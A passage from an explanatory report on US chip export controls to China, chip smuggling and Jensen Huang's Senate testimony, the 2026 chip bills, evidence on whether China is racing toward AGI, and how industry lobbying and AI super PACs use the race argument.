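A Chinese company can get around a control that applies only to goods entering China by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere. In the autumn of 2023, the Commerce Department blocked chip sales to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operated, as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations explains. In January 2025, the Biden administration folded these restrictions into the broader AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025 but did not formally replace it.

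Feith thinks this reopened the gap. Chinese firms still could not import Blackwells, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200, but their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore apparently could buy servers containing them. Commerce first stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

Over the same period, Trump changed course on direct sales:

- **April 2025:** The administration blocked exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made for China. Its high memory bandwidth makes it useful for running AI models on a large scale.
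- **July 2025:** It allowed the H20 again, in the month when the Action Plan called for denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries.
- **December 2025:** Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more capable H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the United States.
- **January 2026:** Commerce began to consider licences for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case.

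According to Feith, Trump made clear in November 2025, a month before the H200 decision, that China should not get Blackwells. The 25 percent payment makes sense if the aim is to profit from a market America leads, but it is hard to justify if each chip brings a rival closer to a decisive advantage, since no payment could make up for that.

No H200s had reached Chinese companies by April 2026, and Feith suspects that resistance in Beijing was partly responsible. He suggests that some officials there may have wanted Chinese labs to rely on Huawei, while others may have been waiting for Blackwells or getting better chips in other ways. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December. It had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the previous quarter.

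In November 2026 the administration closed several of the remaining gaps. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes a 16 November rule that requires licences to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule also stops Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips they are not allowed to buy. Previously, they could use these chips through the cloud without the chips crossing a border. The rule did not settle the argument about older chips. Within days, Bessent said older chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

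### Smuggling and the Huang hearing

Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is about 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China, but the range is wide enough that the true share could be very different.

Criminal cases are firmer evidence that smuggling happens, but they don't show its total size. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Reuters, which Feith cites, reported that Super Micro's buyers included two Chinese universities close to the People's Liberation Army. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, used the case at the April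 hearing to argue that smuggling was "pervasive" and that America had to keep a decisive lead.

Nvidia had long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China. At the December hearing, Huang told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," which NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. He maintained that Nvidia followed the export rules but could not control where its chips went after they passed through server makers, data centres and cloud companies. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them.

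Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that US officials are investigating over chips diverted to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, after inspections of Megaspeed's data centres. Huang said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment there (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang also had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He said he had not believed she had such ties and had never given her sensitive information.

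McGuire thinks there were warning signs much earlier. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly created Singapore company took it over and three weeks after Washington blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered firms everywhere. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Even after Nvidia stopped selling to it, Megaspeed reportedly kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible supplier was the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The affiliate could have obtained AI chips because the rules do not stop companies from selling them to Chinese firms inside the United States.

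McGuire wanted the hearing to establish how many chips had reached China, but it did not. He calls the affair "a massive compliance failure" at the very least, though investigators have not yet determined what Nvidia knew.

Both sides can use the smuggling as evidence. It shows that Chinese buyers badly want American chips, which supports Feith's claim that the controls hurt. It also shows that some buyers can evade the controls, which someone who favours legal sales could cite as a reason to drop them. But the controls still work to some extent if smugglers bring in fewer chips than open trade would, and the evidence on Megaspeed mostly points to gaps that the government could close.

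Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also asked whether Nvidia had played down the military risks when it applied for export licences. Huang replied that the company had argued the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. That may well be true, but it weakens the case for selling. If China's generals avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply, its ministries and large companies have a similar reason not to depend on them.

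### Do controls make China self-sufficient?

Opponents of export controls say that if China cannot buy American chips, it will learn to make its own, and the United States will lose the customers and its influence over them. Feith replies that China became self-sufficient or took the lead in high-speed rail, solar power, batteries, electric cars, shipbuilding and drones, even though the United States had never imposed comparable controls on those industries. Beijing's drive for self-reliance also began long before the chip controls.

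He adds that the drive is not succeeding at the frontier of AI chips. He cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called the shortage of advanced chips a major constraint.

Feith's examples show that China pursues self-sufficiency with or without American controls, but not that controls have no effect on how hard it tries. A Chinese lab that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to use Huawei's weaker ones, but if it loses that option, it will have to help Huawei improve them. The current shortage doesn't settle the question either, because controls can hurt China now and still encourage it to build a stronger industry later.

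But the case for selling chips to China depends on Beijing letting its companies stay dependent on American chips, and the delay over the H200 suggests that it might not. If Chinese officials limit purchases anyway, American permission to sell will do less to slow Huawei than Nvidia assumes.

Controls on chipmaking equipment may matter more here than controls on chips. Feith points out that finished chips give China compute now, while the equipment lets it make its own later. China still buys enormous volumes of this equipment, some from American firms through loopholes and some from Japanese and Dutch suppliers. Current policy therefore gives Chinese companies a reason to replace American chips while letting them buy many of the tools to do it. Even someone who favours selling chips to keep China dependent has a good reason to want stricter limits on equipment.

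Withholding chips helps the US early, because Chinese labs have less compute straight away, while the harm from a stronger Huawei would build up over many years. Anyone who thinks the next two or three years will decide the contest should worry much less about that harm than someone who expects a long competition for customers.

### The chip bills and the defence bill

By June 2026 the Senate had before it a package of bills to tighten the controls. The three that advanced furthest would close different gaps:

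| Bill | Gap | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Direct sales and remote access | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restricts Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggling | Directs Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
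| MATCH Act | Chipmaking machines | Restricts sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese equipment, after giving allies 150 days to align their own controls |

Supporters tried to attach export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate version in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). That month Beijing denounced the plan to add three such measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, and the two chambers still had to agree on a common text.

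Opponents had reason to think they could get the measures removed. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had lobbied successfully to remove a similar proposal, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) described a new lobbying effort in September 2026. In November the conservative columnist Todd Tiahrt called for a "clean" defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026). This was also a race argument, since on the economic view a weaker American chip industry is one way of losing the race.

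This time the lobbying had not succeeded by early December. House and Senate leaders agreed to include the three bills in the defence bill, and Scott gave the approval they still needed on 3 December, shortly before Huang testified. At the hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and challenged Huang for now claiming to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 5 December, but McGuire expected it to approve the three measures before the end of the year.

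Negotiators softened part of the MATCH Act. An earlier draft would have banned companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, from servicing restricted equipment in China. The revised text would let them do so with American permission. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue to come from China this year. McGuire notes that the bill would still ban exports to China of all ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which are one step less advanced than the extreme ultraviolet models that China already cannot buy.

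Some supporters of the bills do not want a fast race. Warren backs all three, and in her opening statement she also called for reining in "unlimited development" of AI at home. She argued that whatever Americans thought about regulation, they did not want the Chinese military to use American AI against them. Feith takes the same position on chips but favours light regulation. He sees no contradiction, arguing that free enterprise has never required a country to sell its most sensitive technology to a hostile power.

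The AI Overwatch Act would mostly write into law a limit Trump already says he supports, since he has repeatedly ruled out selling Blackwell chips to China. The Commerce Department could still license sales of the older H200 case by case unless Congress objected in time. The bill would therefore make it harder for a president to offer Beijing the best chips in a deal, but it would not settle whether selling older ones helps America win the race.

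## Is China running the same race?

Both sides of the chip dispute assume that China is trying to win. Since at least 2017, China's leaders have wanted the country to lead the world in AI. It is much less clear that they want to reach AGI before the United States, and that is the contest in which coming second would matter most.

### What Chinese leaders and companies say they want

The State Council's 2025 AI+ Initiative is China's most comprehensive statement of AI policy. Transformer points out that it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the 2015 Internet+ programme, it aims to spread a technology through many industries, and its most urgent purposes are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems.

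The 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing released in March 2026, comes closer to the American idea. It says China would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this cautious wording as a sign that the government has not committed to any approach. The Chinese term for AGI also translates as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a threshold that someone will cross first. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

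The plan is far more forceful about chips, calling for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who testified to the House's China committee in April 2026, compared China's pursuit of chip self-sufficiency to the Manhattan Project. So Beijing's crash programme is aimed at a secure supply of chips. Robots and other machines that use AI in the physical world are another priority, and a main target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund.

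The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, however, have all said they want to build AGI. At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the eventual goal. Chinese scientists disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think that true AGI will have to act in the physical world, so they doubt that ever larger language models will achieve it.

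These companies spend far less than their American rivals. According to Chan's Brookings testimony, Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

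But low spending is weak evidence of modest aims. Chan attributes much of the difference in spending to a shortage of advanced chips and capital, and a company that wanted AGI but could not buy the chips might spend about as little as one that did not want it. The government's handling of the country's compute is better evidence. Transformer found no concerted move to bring compute under central control, and any serious state programme to build AGI on the American model would need that control.

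*China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports that an AI expert from a leading Chinese university addressed the question at a meeting in Tokyo. The expert said that China's big AI companies were pursuing AGI but that the idea was not driving Communist Party policy. Kulacki does not name the expert, and a Chinese academic at an international meeting would probably not contradict the official line. Still, the account fits both the published plans and the lack of any central project.

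### How large is the gap?

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate its capacity in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. AI servers give off a lot of heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a building show roughly how much power its computers can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts in total. The researchers judged that three were running, from signs such as water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured blurs where fans were turning.

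Cottier and Bye then worked out which chips were probably inside, using estimates of Huawei's sales and assuming a delay of four months between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100, so the Horinger site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is highly uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2 even if the figure for Colossus 2 is exact.

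Comparing the two countries' largest sites does not show how much compute each has in total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That is almost nine times the 170 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives for the computers now running at that site.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) compared production instead, converting each side's expected 2026 output into equivalents of the B300, a recent Nvidia chip. By its figures, which Feith gave the Senate, the United States would produce about 6.89 million and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, which is the basis for the estimate of 1 to 2 percent. But the Chinese figure covers only Huawei, which accounted for about half the sales of Chinese-made AI chips in China in 2025, so total Chinese output could be around twice as high. In *How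 far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip and found Huawei roughly 25 times behind.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, gives a much smaller ratio because it counts all the compute that Chinese firms can use, including chips they smuggle in or rent abroad.

| Comparison | American advantage |
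|---|---|
| Largest US site and Horinger, late 2026 (Cottier and Bye) | About 14 times |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output (Somala and Bye) | About 25 times |
| All US output and Huawei's, 2026 (IFP) | About 43 to 111 times |
| Compute in the US and compute available to Chinese firms, forecast for 2027 (Rhodium Group) | About 7 times if Washington lets Chinese firms rent American compute, 12 times if it enforces strict controls |

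Rhodium's figures are the most relevant to whether a Chinese lab could train a frontier model next year, since a lab can use rented or smuggled chips as well as Chinese ones. The better Washington enforces its controls, the more China's own production will matter. Epoch AI expects that production to remain low. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Rhodium is less certain about the longer term. It forecasts that, under strict controls, the American advantage in 2030 will be between 5 and 17 times, depending on how quickly Chinese chip factories expand.

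The gap between the models themselves is much narrower, and harder to measure. One way to measure it is to compare test scores or people's preferences. *US vs China*, an anonymous website that collects such figures, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the best American and Chinese models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The source is Arena, a leaderboard on which people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Two models may both answer everyday questions well, so voters can rate them almost equally even when one is much better at difficult tasks that take hours.

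The other method measures how many months it takes for a Chinese model to match what an American one could already do. Chan put the lag at "several months or more" in April 2026, with a clear American lead in mathematics, coding and long tasks. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months as the United States tightened its controls and American companies cracked down on distillation. Outsiders can apply either method only to models they can use, so neither covers a lab's unreleased work.

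Chinese labs trail American ones by only months despite a sevenfold gap in compute, partly because they have learned to use compute more efficiently. Many of their models activate only a fraction of the network for each word, and some store their numbers at very low precision, which saves memory. Distillation from American models also helps, but Chan thinks it can improve a model only so far, and American researchers recognise many of the Chinese labs' methods as real advances.

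### The "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, wrote a 2026 book chapter called *The most dangerous fiction*. The fiction he means is the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

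He writes that "the world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction," and calls this one dangerous because it could come true through the security dilemma described earlier. If the United States sprints, Beijing could decide to do the same, and the Americans would then have the rival they had imagined.

One anecdote suggests that American rhetoric matters in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

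The history of chip policy is stronger evidence that China reacts to the United States. According to Chan, restrictions under the first Trump administration and then under Biden "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". Those efforts had already begun, and Beijing sped them up because it was losing goods it needed, which is a much stronger motive than a speech about winning a race.

So far, the timing also counts against the idea that American talk of a race would push China into one. Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, and a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. In its five-year plan sixteen months later, Beijing promised only to "explore" AGI. One possible reason is that Washington has acted inconsistently. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government determined to reach superintelligence first would hardly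 have kept loosening its limits on chip sales to its only serious rival.

### Why China's aims may not settle the matter

Government aims can change much faster than five-year plans. Officials in Washington took AGI far more seriously after ChatGPT appeared, and Beijing could change its mind as quickly if AI systems began to build their own successors without human help. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes what might follow. It argues that the compute in a single project is what matters, because each country divides its chips among many companies. Suppose American firms have six times as much compute as Chinese firms, and the best-supplied American developer controls a sixth of the American total. A Chinese state project that took over every chip available to Chinese firms would then match that developer. In practice, the chips are of different kinds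 and spread across many places, some of them abroad, and the rest of the economy would have to do without them. But the example shows that a large national lead does not rule out a rapid change of course.

Comparing the Chinese government's plans with the ambitions of American companies is also misleading. The AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI, but neither does the White House's Action Plan, so the omission doesn't prove that China isn't racing any more than it proves that the United States isn't. American companies are pursuing AGI with their own money, and DeepSeek and Alibaba could do the same without instructions from Beijing. Chinese and American companies have similar ambitions but very different resources.

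Others argue that a close follower matters even if it isn't trying to win. Several Chinese labs let anyone download their models, so a capability that appears first in America may be available to criminals everywhere some months later. That is a good reason to care about the safety of Chinese models, but a weaker reason for American labs to hurry, because a lab that relies partly on distillation will also slow down if the models it learns from improve more slowly. In the model of a race described earlier, the follower cuts corners because it wants to win. A follower content to stay a few months behind would have no reason to do that, although the leader might not be able to tell that it was content.

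Beijing may also be hiding its real priorities. Its military and security agencies have long worked on AI, and Rendall and colleagues limit their judgement to China's public behaviour. But the leadership also uses published plans to tell ministries, provinces and investors what to support, so a plan that concealed the main goal would mislead the people who had to carry it out. A very large training site would be hard to hide too, because analysts can see in commercial satellite images whether its cooling fans are turning. Secret research into better algorithms would be much easier to hide, as would a project that used many smaller sites or rented capacity in foreign data centres.

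The evidence supports a narrower claim than either side usually makes. The Chinese state is competing hard to adopt AI, make its own chips and use AI in its armed forces. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI and are months behind the leaders. There is little sign that the state has joined them in a race to AGI, but nothing would prevent it from doing so.

### Would China accept limits?

In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on regulating AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it".

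Beijing would benefit if only America stopped building, so Kelly's suspicion is reasonable for a one-sided halt. It doesn't apply in the same way to rules that bind both countries, the kind of cooperation the panel was meant to promote. But two scientists can't commit their government to anything, and the event didn't test what Beijing would accept.

Suspicion of contacts with China has harmed people in the United States before. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Many of its cases against academics were about whether they had disclosed Chinese funding or positions, and several failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology four months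 later. When the department ended the programme in February 2022, it denied that bias had driven the cases but conceded that it had created a harmful perception of unequal treatment.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). They found widespread fear, which led many to consider leaving the country or no longer applying for federal grants. Publication records also showed a steady rise in the number moving back to China. The China Initiative covered every field of science, so it would be wrong to blame this on talk of an AI race, but it shows that a campaign against a foreign rival can harm people at home. The initiative also hurt the US in the AI race, since Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022.

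Despite the attacks on Sanders, Trump and Xi agreed at their summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported former American officials' argument that the talks would help Washington learn about China's progress and weak points, even if it did not trust China.

The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the text. The American version uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name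 for AI in general.

Such a channel could be valuable if a system got out of control, because each government would need to know quickly that the other had not launched an attack. But the announced terms include no limit on training and no inspections. Trump had rejected a slowdown less than two weeks before the announcement, so he could not credibly ask Xi for one. China's willingness to accept a verified limit therefore remains untested. Its leaders' interest in AI governance, which Kulacki's Chinese colleague stressed in Tokyo, is only a modest reason for hope.

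On 11 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Five days later, shortly before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese companies. Rhodium calls the rule the biggest step on technology controls of Trump's second term, and says Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

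## Who makes the race argument in Washington, and what do they want?

There is little sign that Beijing is racing to AGI, yet many people in Washington assume it is. Rendall and colleagues write that much of the lobbying behind this view comes from the technology industry. Companies have used the race argument since at least 2018 to resist rules and to ask for military contracts, public money and new data centres.

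### Resisting rules

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), testified to the Senate after it emerged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Transformer recounts that he warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. If the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, when he jogged around Tiananmen Square, he had been courting the Chinese government.

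A news photographer captured Zuckerberg's notes for his testimony, which included an answer in case anyone suggested splitting up his company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) traces how companies and their allies went on to use this argument against antitrust and privacy bills. (AI Now is a research group that criticises the power of large technology companies.)

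In 2021 the House was considering bills that would have limited mergers by the largest technology companies and made them share data with competitors. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, published a paper warning that the bills threatened national security. It complained, among other things, that the merger limits would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals. Former senior defence officials made a similar argument in a letter, and Politico later found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce used the race argument against a federal privacy bill, saying America was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI".

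AI Now replies that China restricts its companies too. Beijing had begun to enforce antitrust law more aggressively against Alibaba and Tencent and had passed a growing body of data-protection law. This weakens the claim that only American companies would face restrictions, although AI Now accepts that passing a law does not guarantee its enforcement. President Biden's 2021 order on competition drew the opposite conclusion from the rivalry with China, that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. None of the bills became law in that Congress, but AI Now does not show that worry about China stopped them.

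The American Edge Project is funded by Meta, and its head accused Bernie Sanders of falling for Chinese propaganda. In 2025 it ran advertisements on Facebook and television warning that the United States was in an AI race with China and had to "protect America's competitive edge". Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and let China surge ahead. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with a similar warning about SB 1047, a California safety bill.

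### Asking for money and contracts

Defence contractors use the race to argue for more government spending. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Both companies pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and the department's request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over the same period, according to Transformer, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won a deal worth $249 million.

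Some of the demand already existed in government. In 2019 Mark Esper, the defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. Wang kept pressing the case, and the day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

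AI Now thinks the race with China has been perhaps the most effective argument for public funding of AI. Its example is a proposed national research resource, which would give academics and small companies access to data and computing power. The National Security Commission on AI had warned that a few large companies were coming to dominate AI, and supporters presented the resource as a way to "democratise" the field. But under the plan, AI Now expected the government to rent the computing power from those same companies, which would strengthen them further.

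OpenAI combined several requests in its 2025 comments on the government's planned AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that the company invoked it in every policy proposal. It gave beating China as a reason to:

- build data centres faster
- have government agencies use more AI
- loosen copyright restrictions on the material that companies use to train models.

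The race is a stronger argument for some of these requests than for others. A shortage of data centres would slow American developers in any of the four contests. More government use of AI matters mainly for adoption and military strength, and would also bring OpenAI customers. A ban on training with copyrighted works could put American companies behind Chinese ones that ignored such limits, but an obligation to pay authors would mostly affect who bears the cost. Counting mentions of China doesn't show whether that cost would be high enough to slow anyone down.

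Politicians sometimes use the race to ask companies for concessions. *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) reports that China came up in nearly every session of the Hill and Valley Forum, a conference for lawmakers and technology executives, in March 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson asked companies to "accept some minor constraints" and keep their chips and data centres out of rivals' hands. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, rejected both overregulation and a "blank check" for Silicon Valley. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, wanted America to "play offense" but thought AI labs were too obsessed with AGI and that China was a little more practical about using AI for economic advantage.

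### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as they do not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The network promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In practice, it wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

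Almost all the money in the Leading the Future network comes from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a database that the writer Molly White runs, put the network's total at $80.8 million in late November 2026. The lead committee passes money to one super PAC that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans. A fourth committee began advertising in October for candidates who support data centres. The network also includes Build American AI, the group run by Nathan Leamer, which does not have to name its donors.

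Public First, a competing network that supports stronger safeguards, formed some months later and also has an arm for each party. Its parent organisation, Public First Action, does not have to disclose its donors either. It said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million on the condition that the money not be used to influence elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Transformer reported that neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed this restriction, despite a string of news articles suggesting that the money would fund super PACs. The gift can still help campaigns indirectly, because it can pay for other work and free unrestricted donations for elections. Dario Amodei and five Anthropic employees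 also gave about $3.2 million of their own money directly to the super PACs, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

| Network | Aim | Spending on 2026 congressional races |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national rulebook | $37.3 million in 50 races, by late November |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | $23.3 million in 14 races, by late October |
| All AI super PACs | Various | $79 million in 68 races, by early November |

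The last figure comes from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and is consistent with another count. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) put combined spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries at $250 million, $170 million of it from crypto. Leading the Future copied its methods from the crypto network Fairshake, and the two share a strategist.

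The networks' fundraising claims are harder to check than their spending. In April 2026 Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is far more than the total in its committees' filings seven months later. Money held by Build American AI might explain part of the difference, but that group does not publish its accounts in the same way.

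A single primary accounted for about a third of the two networks' spending. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, was running for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent $13.2 million for him. Fortune (2026) put the total at $27 million, counting other committees that favour safety rules. Bores lost, and the winner promised not to be guided by either side. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records and race ratings that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

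Meta has its own committees, which focus on the states. It put $45 million into one to fight state AI bills and was adding $65 million for two others, one for each party, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

The two main networks disagree about regulation much more than about China. Leading the Future's backers argue that regulation would help China, while Anthropic wants both safety rules and a large American lead. A voter who only wants America to stay ahead could find a reason to support either network.

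### Two studies of influence

Transformer's account of this lobbying draws on *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors. The paper traces how the industry used the race story from 2017 onwards to argue for policies including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Its evidence consists of public statements, such as testimony, white papers and advertisements, which it compares with what each speaker wanted from the government.

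Transformer also reports on careers and money. Michael Kratsios, who signed the introduction to the Action Plan, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Under Biden, the people with access included Eric Schmidt and researchers from RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and several people from these circles helped design the chip controls. Officials in both administrations talked about a race with China, but the policies changed along with the people who had access. This suggests that access affects which remedy a government chooses, though Trump's own preferences could explain some of the change.

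A history of this kind can show that companies repeatedly tied their requests to China, but not how often they made the same requests without mentioning China or what officials would have decided if nobody had lobbied them.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes. Industry witnesses, and then senators, often said that AI has tremendous potential benefits and that it is inevitable. They also often expressed what Leach calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values and interests.

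In one of Leach's examples, Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia, warned senators against China's state-driven approach to regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven tradition. In another, William Dally of Nvidia urged them to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce Communist Party values and asked how America could promote AI that strengthened democracy and open markets.

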